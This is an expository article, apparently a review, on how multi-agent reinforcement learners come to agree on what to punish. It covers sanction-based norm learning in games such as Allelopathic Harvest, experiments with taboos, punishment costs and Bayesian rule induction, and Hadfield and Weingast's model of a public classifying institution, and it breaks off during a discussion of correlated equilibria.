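# Shared authorities and norm enforcement among multi-agent learners

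## The problem of getting learning agents to punish the same things

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of artificial agents that share an environment and learn by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. Much of the research concerns mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Everyone gains if all cooperate, but each agent gains a little more by leaving the work to the rest. Human groups often manage such situations with norms. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment in which an agent must work out the rules of a community it has just joined, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. A sanction is an act by which one agent penalises another for what it did.

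Learning agents can also penalise one another, but this deters an act only if enough of them penalise it and don't penalise the alternatives. The question is whether a shared authority that every agent treats as decisive, such as a council, a court or a posted rule, can get them to agree on what to punish.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the practical example of self-driving cars from competing companies, which share the road with each other and with human drivers. The companies may refuse to disclose what their cars are trained to maximise, but any driver, human or machine, can honk. Such sanctions may be the only public signal available in a system like this.

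### The Markov game with sanctions

The usual formal model is the Markov game. It has N players and a set of states S. At each step player *i* receives a private observation, which shows only part of the current state, and picks an action from its own set A_i. The state and the players' joint action fix the probabilities of the next state, and each player collects its own reward r_i. A player's policy is a rule that turns its past observations into probabilities over actions, and learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected value of

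r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The players start with no knowledge of the rules and have to discover through play which actions pay.

Vinitsky and colleagues add sanctions by listing, for each state, the pairs (*i*, *j*) in which *i* can penalise *j*. In their experiments, this means *j* is within range of *i*'s zapping beam. Firing at *j* counts as disapproval, and not firing when *j* is in range counts as approval. They also define a version with public sanctions, in which every player sees a record of who could have zapped whom, what the potential punisher had observed, and what it did.

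In this model, an act is a violation only to the extent that the group tends to punish it. The model does assume that the agents have common knowledge of which events are sanctions, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The agents therefore already agree on what counts as a sanction, but not on which acts deserve one.

### A field of berries

The running example is a game called Allelopathic Harvest. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee et al., 2020) introduced it with five colours of berry and 24 players. A smaller version has since become standard through the suite of test environments described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022). The rules of the smaller version are as follows.

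Sixteen players move around a grid that holds 348 berry plants, at first 116 each of red, green and blue, all unripe. A player eats a ripe berry by walking over it. Each berry is worth 1 point, except that eight players earn 2 for red and the other eight earn 2 for green. Players can use a planting beam to change the colour of an unripe plant. The planter's avatar takes on that colour, so others can see what it planted last, but the avatar may turn white after the player eats a berry. An episode lasts 2,000 steps, and each player sees only an 11-by-11 window of the map.

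Each unripe berry ripens on a given step with probability 0.000005 × *b*, where *b* is the number of plants of its colour. A colour with *b* plants therefore yields up to about 0.000005 × *b*² berries per step, and the field yields most when all its plants are the same colour. The table shows what this formula allows over a full episode, under the generous assumptions that players eat berries as soon as they ripen, each eat the same number, and take their favourites where they can.

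| Field | Berries per player | Points, red-preferring player | Points, green-preferring player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 25 | 42 | 42 |
| Half red, half green | 38 | 76 | 76 |
| All red | 76 | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 76 | 151 |
| All blue | 76 | 76 | 76 |

Every player earns more from a field of one colour (a monoculture) than from a mixed field, even when the colour isn't the one they prefer. The coordination problem is that the group must pick one colour, but its two halves earn more from different picks. The conflict is sharper because a green-preferring player earns no more from an all-red field than from a tidy half-and-half split, so it has little reason to give way while a split seems possible. In the original five-colour version, the ripening rate climbs more steeply as a colour spreads, and the benefit of agreeing is clearer.

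The free-rider problem adds to this difficulty. A player earns nothing for planting and can't eat while doing it. When the colors are evenly split, as they are at the start, turning one green plant red adds only about 0.02 berries to the group's total harvest over an episode. Turning the last stray plant red adds about 7, but the planter can expect only a sixteenth of that. With a discount factor of 0.99, which both Köster and colleagues and Vinitsky and colleagues use, the planter's share has a present value of roughly 0.02 berries, while an average player in a monoculture eats about 0.04 berries in a single step. On these rough figures, a self-interested learner should leave the planting to others.

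Köster and colleagues used a five-colour version of the game to separate the two problems experimentally. When all 24 players had the same favourite colour and the field started in that colour, returns reached their maximum. When the players shared a favourite but the field started mixed, they stopped planting once about 58 per cent of it was one colour, even though there was no rival group. Players split into four equal groups with different favourites did worst. They planted over one another's work, zapped more and ate less. The standard game has both problems from the start.

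### Who punishes, and for what

Zapping is the obvious remedy. Under the standard rules, a first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score, a heavy penalty when a player may finish with fewer than 100.

A player that eats and never plants does a small harm to all fifteen others, so zapping it is third-party punishment, meaning punishment by an agent that the violation did not directly harm, or harmed no more than anyone else. The punisher gives up a step, must wait four more before it can fire again, and earns nothing for zapping, while all sixteen players gain from a better-planted field. Each player would therefore do best to let another do the zapping. Economists call this second-order free-riding, where agents benefit from the order that punishment produces but leave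 the punishing to others. Punishing those who fail to punish raises the same problem, since someone has to bear that burden too.

Several experiments get agents to punish by rewarding them for it. Vinitsky and colleagues add a small reward for zapping in line with the group's past pattern, and in *Altared Environments*, a study of a visible source of rules, the environment rewards agents for zapping the right targets. These experiments can show whether agents come to agree on targets, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would punish at a loss to themselves without the added reward.

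Agents that are willing to punish can still fail to enforce a norm if they disagree about what to punish. Suppose that others zap an agent with probability p_G when it plants green and p_R when it plants red, and that each zap reduces its reward by *c*. Punishment then gives the agent an incentive of c × (p_G − p_R) to plant red instead of green. If eight players zap green-planters and eight zap red-planters equally often, the two probabilities are equal, so the incentive is zero however often they zap, and the zaps only reduce rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues measure a similar difference in their trained agents by comparing the probability that an agent in the dominant colour is zapped with the probability for a free-rider or an agent in the runner-up colour.

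Sanctions may even do harm when agents do not agree on what to punish. In the five-colour game, Köster and colleagues found that conventions formed more thoroughly when they disabled the zapping beam. This shows that giving agents a means of punishment is not enough to produce a norm. It is not evidence against punishment in general, because the beam in that version removed its target for 200 steps, and players could use it simply to clear a rival away from the berries.

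### Too many stable arrangements

One might hope that self-interest would eventually lead all the punishers to the same rule. Game theory gives little ground for that hope. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no player gains by departing alone, and the berry game has several before punishment even enters. Köster and colleagues prove that a monoculture of any colour is an equilibrium so long as

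t < [F(1) − F(1 − δ)] / F(δ)

where F gives a colour's yield at a given share of the field, δ is the share that one dissenter could convert to its own colour, and *t* is how many times more that player earns from its favourite. Under the standard rules yield grows with the square of the share. A dissenter able to convert 5 per cent of the field would need *t* to be above 39 before rebellion paid, and in the game *t* is 2.

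When players can punish each other, a repeated game can have many equilibria. The folk theorem makes this precise for players who meet repeatedly with no known last round. A player's floor is the lowest average payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. If the players are patient enough (in the notation above, γ close enough to 1), any combination of payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives every player more than its floor, can arise in some equilibrium. Everyone follows the pattern of play that yields those payoffs, and the others hold anyone who departs from it down to the floor. Stronger versions of the theorem also deter players from shirking their turn to punish, for instance by making a player that shirks the next target. Second-order free-riding therefore has solutions in principle, but it has a great many of them, and most attach punishment to different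 acts. The berry game fits the theorem only loosely, because its episodes have a fixed length and players see little of what the others do, but the lesson that many equilibria are possible still applies.

Some of these equilibria are pointless and some are bad. In *Reading the Room*, a study of whether language models can pick up a community's norms, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) write, citing earlier work on cultural evolution, that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, including dress codes and greeting rituals. Vinitsky and colleagues' learning agents sometimes settled on blue, though it was no agent's favourite colour, because chance patterns in early play became a norm.

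The hard part is therefore equilibrium selection, which means settling on one of several stable patterns of behaviour. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that repeating a game makes cooperation possible, but that the players need suitable expectations of one another to sustain it. An agent deciding whether to zap a green-planter has to predict whether the others will zap green-planters too, and the others have to predict what that agent will do.

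### What a shared authority could contribute

A shared authority is a source of rulings that a group's members treat as deciding which acts are punishable. *Altared Environments* lists a chief, a group of elders and a court as examples. Researchers call such an authority a classification institution, a term from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In their model of law, ordinary members of the group do the punishing.

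Such a body might do any of three jobs, which everyday talk of "authority" tends not to distinguish. It might announce rules, such as "plant red". It might judge cases, since even a clear rule leaves some in doubt. For example, a white avatar in the berry field may belong to a free-rider or to a hard-working planter that has just eaten. In an earlier version of their game, Vinitsky and colleagues saw agents hurry to recolour berries to avoid being mistaken for free-riders, until the researchers changed how the colours fade. The authority might also punish violators itself, so that members would not have to, but it would then need both the force and the information to act. Dafoe and colleagues define decentralised institutions as those with no central trusted authority to make and enforce decisions for the group, which treats deciding and enforcing together. They need to be separated here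 because an authority that only announces rules or judges cases does nothing to a violator unless the agents act on those rules or judgments.

Three claims about such authorities need testing. One is that learning agents with access to an authority's rulings agree sooner or more fully on what to punish than agents that must infer a rule from rewards and zaps. Experiments can measure this directly, though few have.

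Another claim is that an authority's standing depends on common knowledge. An agent that reads a ruling in private learns which colour is approved, but not whether the others have read the same ruling or expect anyone to act on it. If the claim is right, it matters whether a ruling is public, as well as whether each agent knows its content, so an experiment that only shows agents the rule does not test the claim.

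*Altared Environments* claims that groups which converge on a single authority can keep cooperating when their circumstances and members change. A bolder claim is that an authority becomes necessary as rule sets grow. Agents in the berry game need to agree only on which colour to plant and whether they may punish idlers, whereas Wynn and colleagues describe human norms as quick to change and so dense that almost every act counts as either acceptable or not. With *k* kinds of act there are 2^k possible classifications, which makes 8 for three kinds and over a billion for thirty. That growth does not show that an authority is necessary, since agents might agree on rules one at a time, or extend a few principles to new cases, without one.

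## What learning agents achieve without a shared authority

Whether a shared authority helps depends on what agents can achieve without one. The best-documented evidence comes from four experiments published between 2020 and 2024. Their agents are small neural networks trained from scratch or, in one case, planners that reason about explicit rules. Newer studies, such as that of Wynn and colleagues, test language models instead, so these results are dated, but they still provide a baseline for measuring any benefit an authority adds.

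None of the four studies includes a council, a court or a posted rule. Each still needs some way to define which acts count as violations, and in two of them the researchers' reward function does this.

### Poisoned berries and a pointless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed agents in a foraging game in which one kind of berry is poisonous. The poison is hard to learn about because it acts with a delay, and a reinforcement learner has to trace a fall in its reward back to the action that caused it (the credit-assignment problem). If the illness came 100 steps after the meal, any of the hundred actions in between might have caused it. A discount factor of 0.99 would also shrink the harm to 37 per cent of its size in the agent's calculations.

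Punishment can shorten the delay between eating a poisonous berry and suffering a consequence. The experiment compared a condition with no rule about berries to one in which eating the poisonous kind was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it with a zap. Under the taboo, an agent could learn from the zap to avoid the berry, without connecting the berry to the illness. Agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it.

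A further condition added a taboo on a harmless berry. This is a silly rule, meaning an enforced rule whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. With the taboo, agents learned to punish violations faster and more reliably, they complied more, and the group did better in the middle stages of training, even though agents gave up good food and got zapped for eating it.

The pointless rule helps by giving agents more practice at punishing. Early in training, agents eat whatever they find. If they eat both kinds of berry about equally often, a second taboo doubles the number of violators available to punish, and the skill carries over from the pointless rule to the useful one. In a manuscript version of the paper, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) examined what individual agents had learned and found that they learned about enforcement first and that compliance built on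 this. This order makes sense because an agent has no reason to avoid a taboo berry until others reliably punish eating it. More enforcement early on therefore leads to earlier compliance.

The silly rule helped while agents were still learning to punish, and nothing in this explanation suggests that one would help agents that already know how. The setting is also easy. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, object that berries are abundant in this game, so an agent's interests don't conflict with the group's. An agent that follows the taboo avoids poison and so helps itself, whereas half the players would have to give up what they like best to follow the rule "plant red". They also point out that the experiment used only groups of 12 agents.

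The agents came to punish the same things because they all had the same reward function. It contained the list of taboo berries and rewarded an agent for punishing another that had broken a taboo. Nobody told the agents what the taboos were, but each could discover by trial and error which zaps earned a reward. They didn't need to watch one another or form any view of what the group thought.

A rule of this kind is a hidden rule, which agents are never shown and can learn only from the rewards and penalties attached to sanctioning. *Altared Environments* compares a hidden rule with a visible one. The reward function is in effect a hidden authority, and an unusually powerful one, because it is error-free, consistent and applied to every agent. The taboo experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to enforce a classification that somebody has already fixed, but not whether they could have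 agreed on one themselves.

### A classifier trained on the group's own zaps

Vinitsky and colleagues took the answer key away. Their agents have to learn what the group punishes from the public record of sanctions.

Each agent has two separate neural networks. One is its policy, which chooses actions. The other is a classifier, Ψ, which predicts punishment. For each entry in the public record, it takes the image that the potential punisher saw, *c*, and outputs the probability of a zap. With z = 1 if the player fired and z = 0 if it held back, training adjusts the classifier to minimise

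L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

where M is the number of entries. The loss is small when the classifier gave a high probability to what the punisher in fact did.

The agent then receives an extra reward on top of what it earns from berries:

- +α if it zaps when Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps when Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't zap

In the berry game, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. The policy also takes the classifier's output as input, so the agent can tell before it fires which zaps will earn a reward.

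A detail of the training helps to explain how a faint tendency can grow into a rule. Zaps are much rarer than occasions on which nobody fires. Each training batch therefore draws 32 occasions of the rare kind and 1,024 of the common kind, and the loss averages the two sets separately, which gives them equal weight. As a result, a verdict of 0.5 or more doesn't mean that most agents would fire. For a well-trained classifier it means that

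P(zap | c) ≥ P(zap)

or in words, that agents fire in this situation at least as often as they do on average.

Suppose that early in training, by chance, agents zap green-planters on 3 per cent of occasions and red-planters on 2 per cent. If both kinds of occasion are equally common, the average is 2.5 per cent, so the classifiers classify green-planters as punishable and red-planters as not. Every agent now earns 0.2 for zapping a green-planter and loses 0.4 for zapping a red-planter. The gap between the two zapping rates widens, and the next batch of records produces the same classification. Vinitsky and colleagues call this magnification of chance patterns a bandwagon effect.

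The experiment compared 20 groups trained on the berry game with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the extra reward. With the classifier, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the players' total earnings rose, even after subtracting the penalties from zapping and excluding the extra reward. The number of zaps stayed about the same. The groups did better because they aimed their zaps differently, as one would expect from the incentive c × (p_G − p_R) in the previous section.

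Ten groups also trained on a cleaning game, in which players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans up pollution. If players clean the two types of pollution equally, the apples don't grow, so the group has to pick one type and get enough players to clean it. Here too, the groups with classifiers settled on one type more fully and harvested more, but in this game they also zapped more.

A group is still far from full agreement when one colour covers half the field. By the ripening formula, a field that is half red, a quarter green and a quarter blue produces only about 38 per cent of what an all-red field would. Runs also varied widely around the average. Some groups reached a near-monoculture and kept it, while one returned to complete free-riding late in training.

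### When the group settles on a poor norm

The groups that settled on blue solved the coordination problem but lost most of the benefit, because an all-blue field yields no more reward than one split neatly between red and green.

This happens because the classifier learns how often agents zap in each situation but has no information about how many berries anyone eats. If agents happen to plant blue early on and zap idlers, blue becomes the approved colour, and they zap any agent that later tries red. Vinitsky and colleagues saw some drift away from blue in groups with a high share of it, and suggest that this may be because no agent prefers blue. They also accept that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that they can't fully explain how it selects one norm over another.

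Another limitation, which matters for any comparison with an authority, is that the researchers stop the classifiers from learning part-way through training, after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the cleaning game. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply early on, then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Agents that have begun to cooperate may still receive stray zaps from others that are exploring, and the classifiers may learn from these that cooperation is punishable. Alternatively, the classifiers may forget that an action is forbidden once agents stop doing it, because the record then contains no more examples of agents being punished for it. Agents would then start doing it again.

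The freeze prevents both, but it also fixes what each agent classifies as a violation from a point that the experimenters chose. The agents' behaviour can still drift afterwards. The group can form a norm once, but it has no way to revise that norm if blue turns out to be a bad choice or if the game changes.

### The price of a punishment

Both systems described so far reward agents for punishing the right targets. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested what happens when that reward is too low. Their groups of five agents play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After each round, agents see what the two players did and decide whether to punish them. A player's own partner decides in direct punishment, and randomly chosen outsiders decide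 in third-party punishment.

An agent that punishes another loses 10 points, and its target loses 3. If the target is a defector, the punisher gets back 7 points under one scheme and 12 under the other. Punishing a defector, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call just punishment, therefore leaves the punisher with a net loss of 3 points under the first scheme and a net gain of 2 under the second. An agent that punishes a cooperator loses the full 10 points under both schemes.

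When agents lost 3 points for each just punishment, they never learned to punish, so no group reached cooperation. When they gained 2 points instead, every group converged on cooperation. The experiment compared only these two values, so the exact threshold is unknown, but the result fits the second-order free-riding expected of agents that care only about their own rewards.

The failure under the first scheme is more significant because some of these groups had another possible reason to punish. Each agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some conditions, agents chose their partners by these scores. Popular agents played more games, so an agent might punish at a loss to attract partners, which is a common explanation for costly punishment among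 humans. Here, this incentive wasn't enough to make up for the 3 points lost by punishing.

Under the more generous scheme, third-party punishment led to slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, and groups that could use both cooperated soonest and most. Yet groups with direct punishment earned the most points in total, and groups with both earned the least. The point values explain much of this. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher gains 2 points and the target loses 3, a combined loss of 1. When it punishes a cooperator, the combined loss is 13. Groups with third-party punishment never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast in these groups that the agents met too few defectors to learn properly whom to punish. Groups with direct punishment went through a long early period of defection and misdirected punishment,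 with cooperation taking off only around episode 350 of 2,000, but they ended up punishing more accurately.

As in the taboo experiment, accuracy here means agreement with a rule that the researchers wrote. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe their setting as a top-down normative order, in which a central institution makes the law and individuals choose whether to enforce it, and they say that agents that develop their own norms would be more realistic. Their experiment is therefore evidence about whether agents are willing to punish, but it provides little evidence about how they would agree on what to punish, since there was only one rule and it was built into the rewards.

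### Rules inferred from behaviour

Agents might learn rules without punishment, by watching what others do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this. Their game has apple orchards, a river that slowly fills with pollution, and marked territories that belong to different players. The rules in force include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and obligations for particular roles. For instance, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent polluted.

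The agents start with a list of 68 candidate rules and assume that everyone shares some subset of it. For each candidate *v*, an agent updates its belief after seeing another agent act:

P(v | act) ∝ π(act | v) × P(v)

Here π(act | v) is the probability that an agent would act this way if it followed the rule while otherwise pursuing its own reward. Actions are informative when they seem to go against the agent's own interest. Suppose an agent walks around a ripe apple on a neighbour's land. If a rule-follower would do that nine times in ten and an agent without the rule three times in ten, each sighting triples the odds that the rule exists. A newcomer that starts with 5 per cent confidence would pass 95 per cent after six sightings.

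The agents then comply because the designers gave them a motive to. An agent's reward falls by P(v) × C(v) for each candidate rule that its action breaks, where C(v) is a built-in penalty for violation. Agents do not punish one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say they studied how agents learn the content of norms and left aside what moves agents to obey them.

In the main test, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. It picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions. The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the learner already had a working model of the game and of the other agents, could see everything they did, and only had to choose rules from a list. By the end it had learned, on average, 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it held were real. When just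 one rule was in force, that share fell to 6 per cent. On these averages, the learner ended up with roughly nine to twelve false rules whether the community had one real rule or five.

Some of the false rules came from accidents of the game. For example, learners concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Other false rules differed from real ones only in a threshold. Learners also missed real rules. One rule obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner. The farmer often failed, and learners tended to conclude that no such rule existed, because it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a rule is absent or people are unable to keep it.

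Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with newcomers over three generations. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Agents that were still uncertain also tried out a new set of rules every ten steps, so they often dropped a duty halfway through and gave the next generation less to learn from.

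In a last experiment, three learners started with no norms in common. Each tried out tentative rules and treated the others' behaviour as evidence of what the rules were. Within 300 steps they had converged on a shared set, including many silly rules that benefited nobody. An agent that suspects a rule exists sometimes obeys it, which gives the others more reason to believe in it. This resembles the bandwagon effect among Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, except that it spreads through imitation instead of zapping. Both effects can occur whether or not the rule is useful.

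### The baseline that an authority has to beat

The table sets out what each system supplied to its agents.

| System | What agents observe | What they gain by, besides the game itself | What settles which acts are violations | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Their surroundings | Punishing taboo-breakers | The reward function | One or two taboos |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Their surroundings and a public record of zaps | Zapping as the group does | The group's past zaps, up to the freeze | One colour or pollution type, and no idling |
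| Dasgupta and Musolesi | The two players' last moves and, in some conditions, reputations | Punishing defectors | The reward function | No defecting |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Everything that every agent does | Obeying the rules they believe in | Each agent's inferences from a common list | Up to five |

Learning agents can come to agree on norms without an authority. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did so through sanctions, and the agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's last experiment did so through observation. The case for an authority therefore depends on whether it helps agents agree sooner, on better norms, on more norms, or in a way they can revise.

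When Vinitsky and colleagues trained each classifier in the cleaning game only on the sanctions its own agent had witnessed, the groups did better than groups without classifiers, but worse than groups with the full public record. A complete, accurate record of every sanction, shared by all agents, is a substantial form of common infrastructure. It serves some of the purposes one might expect of a court's published decisions, although nobody issues rulings. It would therefore be easier for an authority to outperform agents without such a record than to outperform Vinitsky and colleagues' agents.

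In every case, the designers also gave the agents a motive to punish or to comply. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's work, enforcement never started when agents lost more by punishing than they received for it. An authority that only issues rulings would face the same difficulty.

The evidence is thinnest on how many rules a group can maintain at once. No group in any of the four experiments had to maintain more than a handful of deliberately chosen rules. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn only norms that leave a visible trace, such as the colour of an avatar. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner considered 68 rules and ended up believing about two false ones for every true one.

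## How a public ruling brings punishers into agreement

Learning agents can drift into agreement about what to punish, but chance plays a large part in which rule they end up with, and they cannot change it on purpose. A public body might do better. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) give the standard account of how it could. They say that legal order exists when an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some acts as wrongful and people largely avoid those acts as a result. The institution in their model has no police and relies on ordinary members of the group to punish. Their examples include medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California, which seem to have kept order this way.

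### Two buyers and a seller

The model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who can trade in each of infinitely many periods. A buyer pays a price P for a good it values at V, and the seller spends *c* to deliver as promised. Occasionally the seller can save *c* by taking a cheaper option, such as a slower delivery service. Some of these options make the good worthless to the buyer, and a given buyer faces one of them in any period with probability θ.

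Each buyer has its own private way of judging whether it has received what it paid for. Most manufacturers might accept a delivery four days late, while one that keeps no stock would consider it a breach. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can work out these judgments with reasonable effort. The buyers also don't care what happens to each other.

No court can fine the seller, so the only penalty is for buyers to stay away. One buyer staying away for one period is too weak to deter cheating, and both staying away is enough, when

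γP / (1 + γ) < c < 2γP / (1 + 2γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the good is worth 100, sells for 60 and costs 35 to deliver properly, and that γ is 0.9. Over two periods, a seller that treats both buyers honestly earns 95. If it cheats one buyer and loses only that buyer's next purchase, it earns 107.5, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, it earns 85, and cheating doesn't pay.

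A threat deters only if its target knows what will trigger it. An agreement between the buyers to boycott the seller whenever either of them feels cheated therefore wouldn't deter the seller, who can't foresee what will make a buyer feel cheated. Letting buyers announce their grievances doesn't help, because the seller can't predict the announcements either.

Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution with a public method, R, for classifying any delivery to either buyer. The method might consist of past decisions or a set of incomplete rules, as long as everyone can use it to predict how the institution would classify a new case. Their examples include the English common law, the elders of a village and the Archbishop of Hamburg. Each period then runs as follows:

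1. Each buyer decides whether to buy, and pays.
2. The seller finds out whether it can cut a corner, works out how the institution would classify this, and delivers.
3. Both buyers see what the seller delivered to each of them. A buyer that considers itself wronged says so publicly.
4. The institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful.
5. If it was, both buyers stay away for the next period.

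### Why a buyer carries out the boycott

Punishers need more than agreement about what is wrongful, because they give something up by boycotting and the wrong has already happened. Agreement would be enough in a pure coordination problem. Drivers who agree to keep to the right need little policing, because nobody gains by driving on the left alone. But if θ is 0.1 in the example above, a buyer makes an average profit of 30 per period even from a seller that cheats at every chance. A buyer that boycotts the seller gives up that profit, perhaps over a wrong done to someone else.

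What it stands to gain is deterrence in later periods. Let *r* be the share of the acts a buyer considers wrongful that R also classifies as wrongful. If the seller avoids everything that R condemns, the buyer gains rθV per period, and one boycott is worth its cost when

[γ / (1 − γ)] × rθV > (1 − θ)V − P

The left side is the value of all future protection, and the right side is the profit forgone. With the figures above, the inequality becomes 90*r* > 30, so *r* must be above one third. When R meets this condition, Hadfield and Weingast call it sufficiently convergent for the buyer.

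Future protection depends on this particular boycott because each buyer's judgments are private, so nobody can be sure that R still serves the other buyer well enough. Joining a boycott is evidence that it does. If B doesn't join, A and the seller conclude that B has given up on R. The seller then goes back to cheating, and A sees no point in boycotting alone. Each buyer therefore weighs the loss of one period's profit against the collapse of the whole arrangement. Doubt about the other buyer raises the *r* a buyer needs in order to join. If A thinks there is one chance in five that B won't join, A needs an *r* of about 0.42 instead of 0.33.

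This existence proof shows that if everyone expects boycotts to follow R, nobody gains by departing from the pattern. But nobody gains by starting a boycott when none is expected, so a group with a good institution can go on ignoring it.

In Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, a draft of the same article, one buyer has to go first. A boycotts the seller alone for a period, naming R as its reason, and B decides whether to join in the next. Since A gives up two periods' profit and can't be sure of B, it needs

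r_A ≥ (1/p) × [(1 − γ²) / γ²] × [(1 − θ)V − P] / (θV)

where *p* is the probability, in A's estimate, that B will join. In the running example the right side is about 0.70/p, compared with a bar of 0.33 for B. If A puts *p* below about 70 per cent, no institution is worth the risk, even one that agrees with A on every case. It can therefore take much more to establish an authority than to keep one going.

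### What kind of institution can do this

Legal philosophers have long listed features that distinguish law from mere orders. Lon Fuller's list includes generality, clarity and stability. Hadfield and Weingast try to explain such features in terms of what decentralised punishers need. Their arguments vary in strength, as the table's last column shows.

| Feature | Why punishers need it | Support in the model |
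|---|---|---|
| Universality: the rules address everyone's interests | A buyer whose complaints never count gains nothing by boycotting | Follows from the condition on *r*, but only for those whose help is needed |
| Generality: the rules extend to cases not yet decided | Buyers must estimate how well R will protect them in new circumstances | Needed for a reliable estimate of *r* |
| Stability, and rules that apply to future acts as announced | Today's rulings must be a guide to tomorrow's protection | Needed for a reliable estimate of *r* |
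| Clarity and uniqueness: one answer per case | Punishers must all reach the same classification | Assumed, and shown only to be sufficient |
| Impersonality and neutrality: the answer doesn't depend on who applies the rules | Members can work out rulings for themselves, without asking about every case | Informal argument about larger groups |
| Public reasoning and open process | Members with unusual circumstances must be able to put their case | Informal argument |

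A single answer matters most for learning agents. If the seller misreads R and cheats by mistake, the buyers boycott and the arrangement survives. Disagreement among the buyers about R does more damage, because it is no longer clear why a buyer fails to boycott. B may have given up on R, or may have classified the delivery as acceptable. The ambiguous white avatars in the berry game would leave the same doubt about an agent that doesn't fire. Hadfield and Weingast therefore want an "authoritative steward", a body that makes the final decision on doubtful cases, as well as a set of rules. They expect groups to tolerate little ambiguity, but they didn't model how much.

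They also did not model changes in the rules. R stays fixed, and the buyers only learn more about it. Yet their definition of law includes the ability to change rules deliberately, which Vinitsky and colleagues' frozen classifiers lacked. Whether punishers would stay coordinated while an authority revised its rules is an open question.

### The authority as a correlated equilibrium

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, restate the theory for artificial agents, in terms that don't depend on buyers and sellers. They begin with an ordinary game in which player *i* follows strategy σ_i and receives payoff u_i. Let σ^SW be the combination of strategies that gives the players the largest total payoff. Player *i* faces a cooperation dilemma if it has some other strategy σ_i for which

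u_i(σ_i, σ^SW_−i) > u_i(σ^SW)

where the subscript −i means everyone except *i*. In words, it gains by departing from the best joint plan while the others stick to it, as an agent in the berry game may gain by eating while others plant.

Alongside this game the agents play a sanction game. A move in the sanction game is a whole classification, C_i, which sets out the behaviour that agent *i* will treat as punishable. The agents' classifications together determine the cost v_i that each agent bears from sanctions. Subtracting this cost from the original payoff gives the transformed payoff

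u′_i(σ) = u_i(σ) − v_i(C*_i(σ), C*_−i(σ))

where the asterisks mark classifications that are in equilibrium in the sanction game. Sanctions resolve the dilemma if the departure that used to pay no longer does:

u′_i(σ_i, σ^SW_−i) < u′_i(σ^SW)

If idling gains an agent 5 points, sanctions that take away 4 leave the dilemma in place, while sanctions that take away 6 make idling a net loss. Sarkar and colleagues' definition requires only that one tempting departure stop benefiting the agent, but the dilemma disappears only if this holds for every departure that used to benefit it.

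The remaining problem is that the sanction game itself has many equilibria, and the authority's role is to select one. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are the usual example. If other drivers obey the lights, a driver does best to go on green and stop on red.

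In the sanction game, the recommendation is a classification. Let w_i be agent *i*'s payoff in that game, so that a cost of 2 is a payoff of −2. The authority's rulings form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent and every alternative classification C′_i,

E[w_i(C*_i, C*_−i)] ≥ E[w_i(C′_i, C*_−i)]

where E is the average over the rulings that the authority might issue. Sarkar and colleagues write this inequality with v_i, which they had introduced as a cost. Taken literally, that would have agents follow the authority when doing so costs them more, so v_i has to be read as a payoff at this point.

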